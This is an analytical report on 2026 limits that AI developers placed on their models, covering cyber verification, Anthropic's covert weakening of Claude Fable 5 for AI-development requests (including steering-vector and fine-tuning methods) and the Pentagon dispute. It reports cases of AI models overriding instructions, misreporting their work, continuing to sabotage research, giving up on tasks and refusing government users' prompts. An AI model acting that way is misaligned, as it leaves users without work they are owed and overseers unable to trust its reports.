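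The evidence that filters make researchers switch models consists of Thompson's impression of his field and one well-documented emergency at Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have counted how many security professionals changed models, or asked a representative group why. GLM-5.2 rose in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but those charts cover every kind of work. CNA also notes that the model is cheap and nearly as good at programming as its American rivals, which would explain its popularity even if cyber filters played no part.

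Some researchers have probably switched to GLM-5.2, since it is free to download. But it was much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8 at writing exploits in the US government's tests, so people who switch for that work probably lose some capability. They may well keep using Claude or GPT for everything else, as Stagno's team does.

### What verification costs

An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Most employees of a security company won't mind, but these checks are harder for researchers who publish under a pseudonym, which some do because their work upsets criminals or large companies.

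Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff may review conversations that an automated system flags. A security team's conversations can describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, which anyone who stole the data could use to break in. Some large customers are exempt. Anthropic plans to let others keep the records in cloud storage that they control, which would reduce the risk considerably.

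Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes a researcher whom the filter blocked and Anthropic approved within three hours, and calls the original block "the right call". In the newsletter's view, Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published findings or conference talks, which would make approval slower for a capable beginner. Anthropic's current target of two days for Defense Access is reasonable for somebody planning ahead, but OpenCode's attackers would have finished by then. Organisations that might need these models in an emergency would be wise to apply in advance.

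Security firms face an additional delay because they work for clients. By default, approval covers only a member's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission for each service it sells. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model directly. Escape, a member whose platform consists entirely of offensive security tools, welcomes the programme as a way to use frontier models in its research, but its customers wouldn't automatically get the same benefit.

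Dependence on the developer seems to be the most serious drawback for a business. Anthropic's approval email from early September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the customer to the uses described in its application and allowed Anthropic to narrow or revoke the access. Small mistakes can also interrupt work. If a company exceeds its number of approved users in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to models. A firm that loses its approval while a competitor keeps it could lose clients even if its own work has not got worse. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, told reporters he disliked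 large private companies deciding alone what counts as acceptable security work.

### The case for filtering broadly and making exceptions

Developers reply that the realistic alternative to a filtered model is often no public model. In early June 2026, Anthropic still thought no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model. A week later it released Fable 5, which it could do because it blocked cyber requests, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. As with biology, it didn't wait for a precise filter. OpenAI did much the same in September, when it released Astra but held back its strongest cyber functions.

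This argument holds for most users, who rarely ask a model to break into anything. Security researchers, like biologists, gained less. But an unfiltered release would also have helped attackers, and a complete delay would have left researchers with the same older models they got under the filter. For them, the relevant comparison is between a broad filter with slow exceptions and one with fast exceptions.

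On that measure Anthropic improved only gradually. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August), it promised to widen the verification programme and to add Mythos-class models later, which it did in October. It also let business customers run Mythos 5 inside its scanner, Claude Security. That is a sensible compromise, because a company can use the strongest model to find flaws without getting a general assistant for hacking.

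Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models. His argument is most convincing for tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as reading the logs of an attack, because refusing those tasks protects hardly anyone. It is weaker for the hardest attacks, which only the best closed models can manage. After the Hugging Face incident, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued that developers should keep their safeguards but vary access by user. Anthropic's tiers largely follow that advice, although a defender who first learns of them from an error message during an attack still has to wait for a decision.

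## Claude Fable 5: limits on helping others build AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters, most of which notified users when they sent a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a user asked for help building a frontier model, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less capable without notifying the user.

Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Critics found the passage within hours. Late Wednesday evening, the company ended the secrecy, as Understanding AI reported, but kept the restriction.

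The limit on helping others build AI models is harder to defend as a pure safety measure than the limits on biology and cybersecurity, because people who build frontier models usually compete with Anthropic for customers.

### How to make a model quietly worse

Anthropic aimed the restriction at work such as pretraining pipelines, which prepare the enormous amounts of text that a model first learns from; distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips; and the design of the chips themselves. Ordinary programmers and most AI researchers hardly ever do this work.

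*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording of the passage, in which Anthropic named three methods of weakening Fable's answers. Anthropic later rewrote the passage.

With prompt modification, the developer's servers change the user's prompt before it reaches the model. They could add an instruction to give only general advice, for example. The user doesn't see the change.

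A steering vector changes the model's internal activity instead. At each stage of processing, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can compare these lists for two sets of examples, such as careful and careless answers, and take the average difference as a direction, v. During a conversation the developer then replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets how hard to push and which way. The weights stay the same, so the developer can push on one request and leave the next alone.

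Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones untouched. In a common version, the developer replaces a large table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are long, thin tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 160,000 numbers between them, less than 0.2% as many. An add-on of this kind is cheap to train, and the developer can switch it on only for flagged requests.

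Anthropic didn't say how much worse the answers would be. According to section 7.6 of the system card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic noticed partly because the failures came with apparent distress, which it monitors for in case its models have something like welfare. It reports that the launched version caused no more of this than the unrestricted model showed. Staff also gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed it. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the main ones by launch. The prototypes suggest that it is hard to make a model slightly worse at one subject without disrupting its reasoning.

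Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected at those organisations would be much higher. If they made up 0.1% of customers and used Fable as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. AI companies probably use it more than most customers do. If they used it ten times as much as the average customer, the share would be about 3%.

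### The fear of speeding up careless developers

Anthropic traced the restriction to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which assessed the dangers from all its models together. Fable's system card quotes a passage in which the company worried about accelerating other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

In a hypothetical case, Fable 5 lets a rival finish a model in six months instead of nine. If the rival tests its models badly, a poorly protected system arrives three months sooner, and people working on defences have three months less to prepare. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break its contractual ban on building competing models.

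Anthropic didn't claim to know how serious the danger was. In February it rated the risk from automated research as very low, with the caveat that acceleration was difficult to analyse. In June it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its threshold for automating AI research. Its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing the company's researchers, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reached a view consistent with Anthropic's, although it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

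So Anthropic was restricting help that it considered useful but not transformative. On his blog, Thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out a tension between treating the ability as dangerous in a rival's hands and saying that the company's own threshold is far off. But Anthropic also imposed strict filters in biology and cybersecurity before the model had reached the highest risk level on its scales. It habitually acts early, so doing so here doesn't by itself suggest a commercial motive.

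### Why it hid the limit

Anthropic gave its reasons for the secrecy only when it was ending it. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

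If every blocked request produces a notice, a laboratory that wants forbidden help with splitting a training run across chips can keep rephrasing its request until the notices stop. To prevent this, the developer needs a wide safety margin like the one in Fable's cyber filter. Without notices, the laboratory can't easily tell whether a poor answer is due to the filter or to the model not being very good at the problem.

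This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but honest users can't tell the difference either. Somebody whose harmless request gets a bad answer doesn't know to report it, so the developer loses one of its best ways to learn about mistakes. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check it, and Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim that the true rate must be much higher.

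Secrecy would also have worked less well against the richest rivals. A large laboratory could find the weak spot by giving Fable a few hundred training problems with known solutions and comparing its results with those of other models.

### Misleading the user

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the most detailed objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought Anthropic was within its rights to filter biology and cybersecurity openly, however frustrating the filters were, but he objected to Anthropic misleading users. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a notice, as it had for the other subjects.

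In Anthropic's defence, it had disclosed the practice in its own document, which is where the critics read about it. The first version did not reroute any requests, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes researchers discovering that Fable quietly rerouted them to a lesser model. Mowshowitz adds that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, for example to keep a model from being sexual or violent.

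Neither point helps much. Readers can learn from a paragraph on page 13 that some answers will be worse, but an engineer still can't know whether a particular answer is one of them. People soon notice when a model is prudish, but if Fable recommended a mediocre way to organise a training run, the engineer might pay for a week of computing before finding out. If Fable had openly refused, the engineer would have asked a colleague or another model.

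Many critics called the practice sabotage. The word is a bit strong, since Anthropic had announced that it would limit the model's effectiveness, which is different from planting errors. But leaving out the best method can do as much damage as a mistake to someone who relies on the advice. Lambert's objection is valid, and Anthropic has more or less conceded it.

### Spoiling outside tests

Understanding AI reported a related worry that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly or use it for public-interest AI research.

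A result in the system card illustrates how hidden safeguards could mislead evaluators. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could explain most or all of the gap because it knew that 20.9% of Fable's trials had triggered a visible safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. If Fable had silently weakened its answers in those trials instead, an outside tester would have seen only the 84.3% score and might have concluded that Fable was a slightly worse model.

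The hidden limit would have affected tests of AI engineering, but hardly any benchmark of law or history. AI engineering tests matter a great deal for safety because they indicate how close models are to speeding up their own development. A weakened Fable would have scored too low on them, making models seem further from that point than they were. Except for chosen evaluators such as METR, outsiders would have had scores they couldn't interpret. Visible fallback largely solves this problem because testers can count the flagged tasks and leave them out.

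### Safety as a cover for business

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly raised the status of the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The policy could have that effect even if Anthropic meant everything it said about risk.

Some evidence suggests a commercial motive. In the heading of section 7.6, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", although elsewhere in the card it mostly calls them safeguards for frontier AI development. It justified them partly by citing its terms of service, which forbid competing models whether or not they are dangerous. It had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. A reader of Mowshowitz's post offered a plausible guess at another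 motive, that Fable may have learned from Anthropic's internal documents and could reveal trade secrets.

Other evidence favours the safety explanation. Anthropic had written about acceleration four months before it had Fable to sell. The restriction also covered only a small part of what Anthropic's terms prohibit. A company that only wanted to hinder competitors could have started by restricting customers who build rival chatbots or coding tools on Claude.

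Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably wanted both to prevent a catastrophe and to keep its lead, and that either motive would be legitimate. He is probably right that the motives were mixed. But while customers may reasonably accept some inconvenience to prevent a catastrophe, they have much less reason to accept it so that Anthropic can keep its lead.

Ball seems to have softened quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had soon done the right thing, and he considered its other restrictions crude but basically necessary.

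### A rule that Anthropic didn't apply to itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai and had collected the academics' complaints about GPT-2 in 2019, proposed the opposite rule, that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research and everyone else should have access to it. He argued that by definition the frontier would then stop advancing, and no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. Anthropic had instead allowed itself to use its top model for AI research while hindering others. Howard was arguing from Anthropic's own premise and doesn't himself want to slow AI research down.

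His rule wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. The leading laboratory could still improve its models by ordinary means. The others could use the borrowed model to catch up and then overtake it, which would also advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model, but only if it had agreed to the same rule.

His argument about power is stronger. If AI models speed up AI research, a limit that binds only outsiders widens the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. The system card gives examples of staff using Mythos 5 in their work, including an investigation of a new direction for steering a model. In June the advantage was probably modest, since Anthropic saw no dramatic acceleration in its own progress, but it will grow if the models get better at research.

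Anthropic comes close to a reply in its February report, where it argues that being a frontier company lets it show that safer practices are practical, choose especially beneficial uses for its models and inform the public about their dangers. It adds that it wouldn't preserve its position regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable argument for having a careful company at the frontier, but a weak one for letting that company decide what its rivals may use, because every rival could say the same about itself.

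Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined Fable refusing to help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and argued more broadly that concentrating such abilities slows science down. His example exaggerates what the limit covered. Training a model to read tumour scans doesn't require a frontier language model, and Anthropic said that the vast majority of AI research wouldn't be affected. A cancer researcher was much more likely to trigger the biology filter.

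### The choice between Fable and something weaker

Mowshowitz also offered a partial defence of Fable's restrictions as a whole. He argued that the alternative to Fable was Opus 4.8, which remained on sale under the same conditions as before, and not the unrestricted Mythos 5. A Fable user who is switched to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than one who has to use Opus all the time.

This argument is convincing for cybersecurity and biology but less so for AI development. Anthropic had sold its earlier public models without this safeguard, and it had just reported that the new model was on the expected trend and well below its research threshold. It could probably have released Fable 5 without the limit. If so, the limit deprived the people it affected of something they would otherwise have had.

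Even Mowshowitz rejected the secrecy, and he explained why with rough numbers. If the hidden limit affects 0.03% of requests but makes people nervous about 3% of them, a figure he made up, then out of every million requests, 300 get weakened answers and 30,000 make people wonder whether theirs was weakened. A visible filter ten times as broad interrupts 3,000 requests, and nobody has to wonder about the rest. The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because the broader visible filter does less harm as long as people worry about many more requests than the hidden limit affects.

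### What changed on 10 June

Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week.

| | First version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| Notice in Anthropic's apps | None | Every time |
| Response through the programming interface | A weakened answer | A refusal with a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback |
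| False positives, according to Anthropic | Very few | More, at least at first |

Anthropic also revised the system card and noted the change in a list of corrections dated 11 June. Users had little time to try the new arrangement, because the company switched Fable off on 12 June in response to a government order.

Anthropic's warning about false positives followed from its argument for secrecy, because a filter that people can probe needs a wider margin and so blocks more harmless requests. The increase in false positives may have been small, since Anthropic bills business customers for these refusals and says it does so where false positives are few.

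For people doing the restricted work, the cost depends on how much weaker the substitute is. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the training of a small language model run faster. The system card gives these average results, all measured again on the same hardware in June:

| Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 70 times |
| Mythos Preview | about 61 times |
| Opus 4.7 | about 51 times |
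| Opus 4.8 | about 33 times |

On this task, a user who fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8 would lose more than half of the speed-up. But the older Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one further round of improvements and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. So a rival who was refused by Fable could recover a good part of the loss by using Opus 4.7, or perhaps by telling Opus 4.8 to keep going. The test uses a small model, and the gap could be wider on a real frontier project.

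The reversal addressed honesty towards users and outside testing, but Anthropic still decided by itself which AI research was too sensitive for its best public model, and its own researchers could still use that model without the limit. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought it would have been much better to drop the category entirely. Lambert credited the company with changing quickly but said the change didn't fully repair the broken trust.

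### Later models, and a suspicion that came back

It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the limit in later models. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card, dated 1 September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects and doesn't mention AI development. This is weak evidence that the limit has gone, because the summary for the original Fable 5 gave the same two examples, and the limit on AI development appeared only later in the card. Anthropic's guide for business customers also lists help with competing AI models as a category of refusal. No other large developer appears to have announced a similar filter.

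The suspicion lasted, and in late November 2026 developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the two best-known cases. In one, a developer of pixel-art image models, who posts as Astropulse, showed that a model Claude had helped to build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon was producing clean ones after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed his training runs and built something other than what it described.

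In the other case, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, asked Gemini to check the company's code for sabotage by Claude. Gemini reported that Claude had made the matching system ignore members' preferences about skin tone. Keeper then published a timeline from its work logs. According to the timeline, one of Claude's helper agents had labelled ethnicity a protected trait, another had added skin tone, and a third had deleted the preferences even though a reviewing agent had said a human should decide. Claude had told an engineer that the preferences would stay.

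If the timeline is accurate, Keeper has a serious complaint about an AI system that overrode instructions and misreported what it had done. But a dating app doesn't compete with Anthropic, and judging by the logs, the cause was probably a mistaken idea about discrimination rather than a hidden limit on AI research. A model asked to look for sabotage is also more likely to describe ordinary faults as sabotage.

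The pixel-art case is closer to the June restriction, since it at least concerns training a model. But it is one developer's comparison of two projects, and small image models are far from the frontier language models that Anthropic said it was targeting. More ordinary faults could also explain the case. For example, Anthropic's own list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case in which the model's output falsely stated that it had tested its work from end to end.

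Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that the company denies training Claude to sabotage work. He also notes that, according to Anthropic's system card, the later Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. It can be hard for users to tell whether a model has given up or is holding back on purpose.

This supports Mowshowitz's worry that once a company has announced hidden limits, people will suspect them whenever a machine-learning project goes wrong. It doesn't show that Anthropic brought hidden limits back, but the suspicion is hard to disprove because a hidden limit and an ordinary failure look similar.

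A model might also hold back without a developer imposing any limit. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic considers this unlikely, although outside testers found that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue compromising research once they had started it off doing so. Anthropic counts the limit on AI development as a partial protection, because it gives rival developers less reason to use Fable for important research. This argument is easier to accept for the visible version of the limit, because a hidden one would have made real misbehaviour harder to spot. Any suspiciously bad answer could have come from either the limit or the model's own misbehaviour.

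### Ordinary commercial limits

Developers were protecting their business from competitors long before Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. These bans cover harmless rival products as well as dangerous ones, and enforcement depends on the developer catching the customer and closing the account. Closing an account does little to stop a laboratory that can open new ones under other names. Anthropic told critics that the Fable limit was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries, and a technical barrier makes more sense against them than a contract.

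Measures against distillation protect a model's abilities from being copied, which is slightly different from limiting help with AI development. A laboratory can copy Claude's abilities by asking it 100,000 chemistry questions and training its own model on the answers, without ever mentioning AI development. Asking Claude for help with training software doesn't copy those abilities. Lambert suspects that the copying laboratories mostly want the written-out reasoning that models produce before they answer, and that developers can't fully protect this reasoning without making their models less intelligent. If so, developers are accepting less protection in exchange for a better product. He thinks researchers would be more sympathetic if the companies said so openly.

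A developer can also stop supplying a company. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, at a few days' notice. News organisations had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf's customers lost access because of a proposed takeover that later fell through.

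OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, after SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival Grok models, bought the programming tool Cursor. OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. This gave Cursor's users more than two months to prepare, which was much fairer than how Windsurf's users were treated.

Windsurf and Cursor asked for the same kind of help as thousands of other software companies, but they were cut off because of who owned them or might soon own them. Fable's limit depended on the content of a request, so a university, a start-up and Google would in principle all get the same fallback for the same question. In this respect, the limit looks more like a safety rule than the two cut-offs do.

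### How to tell a safety rule from a competitive one

Anthropic said it feared speeding up developers who lacked comparable safeguards. If that was the reason for the limits, a developer with good safeguards should be able to get an exemption, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered one. Mowshowitz mentions a list of approved users as one of the better alternatives to hidden limits.

Someone would have to judge the applicants for such a list. Anthropic would be a poor choice because it would be deciding whether to help its own competitors, and OpenAI would be unlikely to share details of its unreleased models with Anthropic. An outside examiner with no stake in either company could judge them instead. It would be easier to start with applicants who are academics studying how models learn, since few of them could train a frontier model even with Fable's help.

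A company that believes AI-assisted research is dangerous has reason to limit, or at least measure, its own use of AI for research. Anthropic measures its use and publishes some of the results, but it hasn't limited its own researchers in anything like the way it limited its customers.

Whether Anthropic lifts the limit when other models catch up would be a further sign of its motive. As with GPT-2, a safety limit on help with training software serves no purpose once others offer the same help, so it should end when open-weight models do so equally well. A company protecting its business would have little reason to lift it even then, because it affects so few requests and costs so little to keep. Anthropic hasn't said what would lead it to remove the limit. Under the June design, Opus 4.8 gives rivals the same answer however good their safeguards are.

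## Two disputes with the US government: limits it found too strict and limits it found too loose

In 2026 the US government twice tried to overrule limits that Anthropic had set on its own models. Early in the year the Pentagon wanted the company to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In June officials barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, apparently because they thought its safeguards were too weak.

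### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By early 2026 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, and an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of their dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two lawsuits.

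Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a company declaration that Lin quotes. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, used slightly different words for the same limits. Anthropic's chief executive called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", and explained that the second meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. (The Department of Defense now also goes by the name Department of War.)

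Under that definition, the terms ruled out a drone that picks its own target and fires, but not one that waits for a soldier to approve the shot. The surveillance limit is less clear. Amodei gave the example that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He didn't specify how many people the government would have to watch for it to count as "mass" surveillance.

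Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on use. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic also couldn't read the military's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. If a unit had broken the terms, the company would probably never have found out. The limits therefore depended on the customer choosing to follow them, unlike a biology filter, which works even on users who disagree with it.

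The dispute still belongs with the other cases because it was about whether a model's maker or its customer decides what the model may do. A federal appeals court later connected the contract with the way Anthropic trains Claude, and that connection could affect technical restrictions too.

### From negotiation to ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

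Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the demand. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. He refused the demand and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

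A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this order barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

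On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company received the letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for the Pentagon and the case for the supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should determine what the armed forces do. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who misuses the army.

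Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

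Michael gave an example of this in his court declaration, which says Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in military operations beyond those limits, and she noted that the call was part of an offer to allow exceptions. But the offer wasn't very good, because it could leave a commander waiting for a software company to answer the phone during a missile attack.

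Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. It objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it thought current models weren't reliable enough and could endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. A manufacturer is in a fairly strong position when it warns against unsafe uses of its product, even if the customer is an army.

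The surveillance limit depended more on a political judgement. Amodei conceded that some of this surveillance may currently be legal, but argued that this was only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. The Pentagon's argument is strongest here, because updating the law is Congress's job. That doesn't mean a company has to help with everything Congress hasn't yet banned, since suppliers may refuse to assist with many lawful activities.

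The two arguments are less opposed than they sound. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors to choose from, and Amodei agreed that the Pentagon could choose them. If both had stopped there, the Pentagon would have bought a different model, and each side would have had an easy answer to the question of who decides on lawful military use. Instead, they ended up in court over whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

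### What the other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January instruction covered every contract for AI services, so any developer that signed afterwards presumably had to accept "any lawful use" in some form.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly came with a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published and Lin's ruling describes, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it took over his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the safety layer does. Still, the two approaches differ in what they can prevent. Unlike a contract, a safety layer can stop a model from answering in some cases, but a contract can forbid a use that a technical filter wouldn't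 recognise. For example, a filter looking at one request to match a name with an address can't tell whether it is part of a programme covering millions of people.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). So did former senior military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, and one, from Thayer, supported the government.

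### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March while the case continued. At the start of that decision, reposted as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she described the case as part of "an important public debate". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

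The government's evidence was thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic couldn't do this, because it has no access to a model once the military has it. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might deliver a sabotaged update.

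That is a more serious possibility, since the people who train a model can hide things in it. But Anthropic can't update Claude the way a phone maker updates a phone; it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Lin found nothing in the government's file explaining why those tests wouldn't be enough. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. OpenAI's models would pose the same problem.

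This left only the argument that officials couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of how it had spoken about them to the press. Lin concluded that the officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that they should have heard the company's side before acting.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed the risk of financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during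 a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under an older procurement law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under that law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's conduct fit the definition? | No | Yes |
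| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the measures | Designation remains in force |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent, like the words around it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason.

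Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, used this to link the contract to the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might fail to engage when needed. He cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users.

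The evidence for that worry isn't very strong. In the incident that the government raised repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident is some evidence about the biology filters on public models but little evidence about Claude Gov, which the military had used for a year without complaining about its performance. Katsas also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

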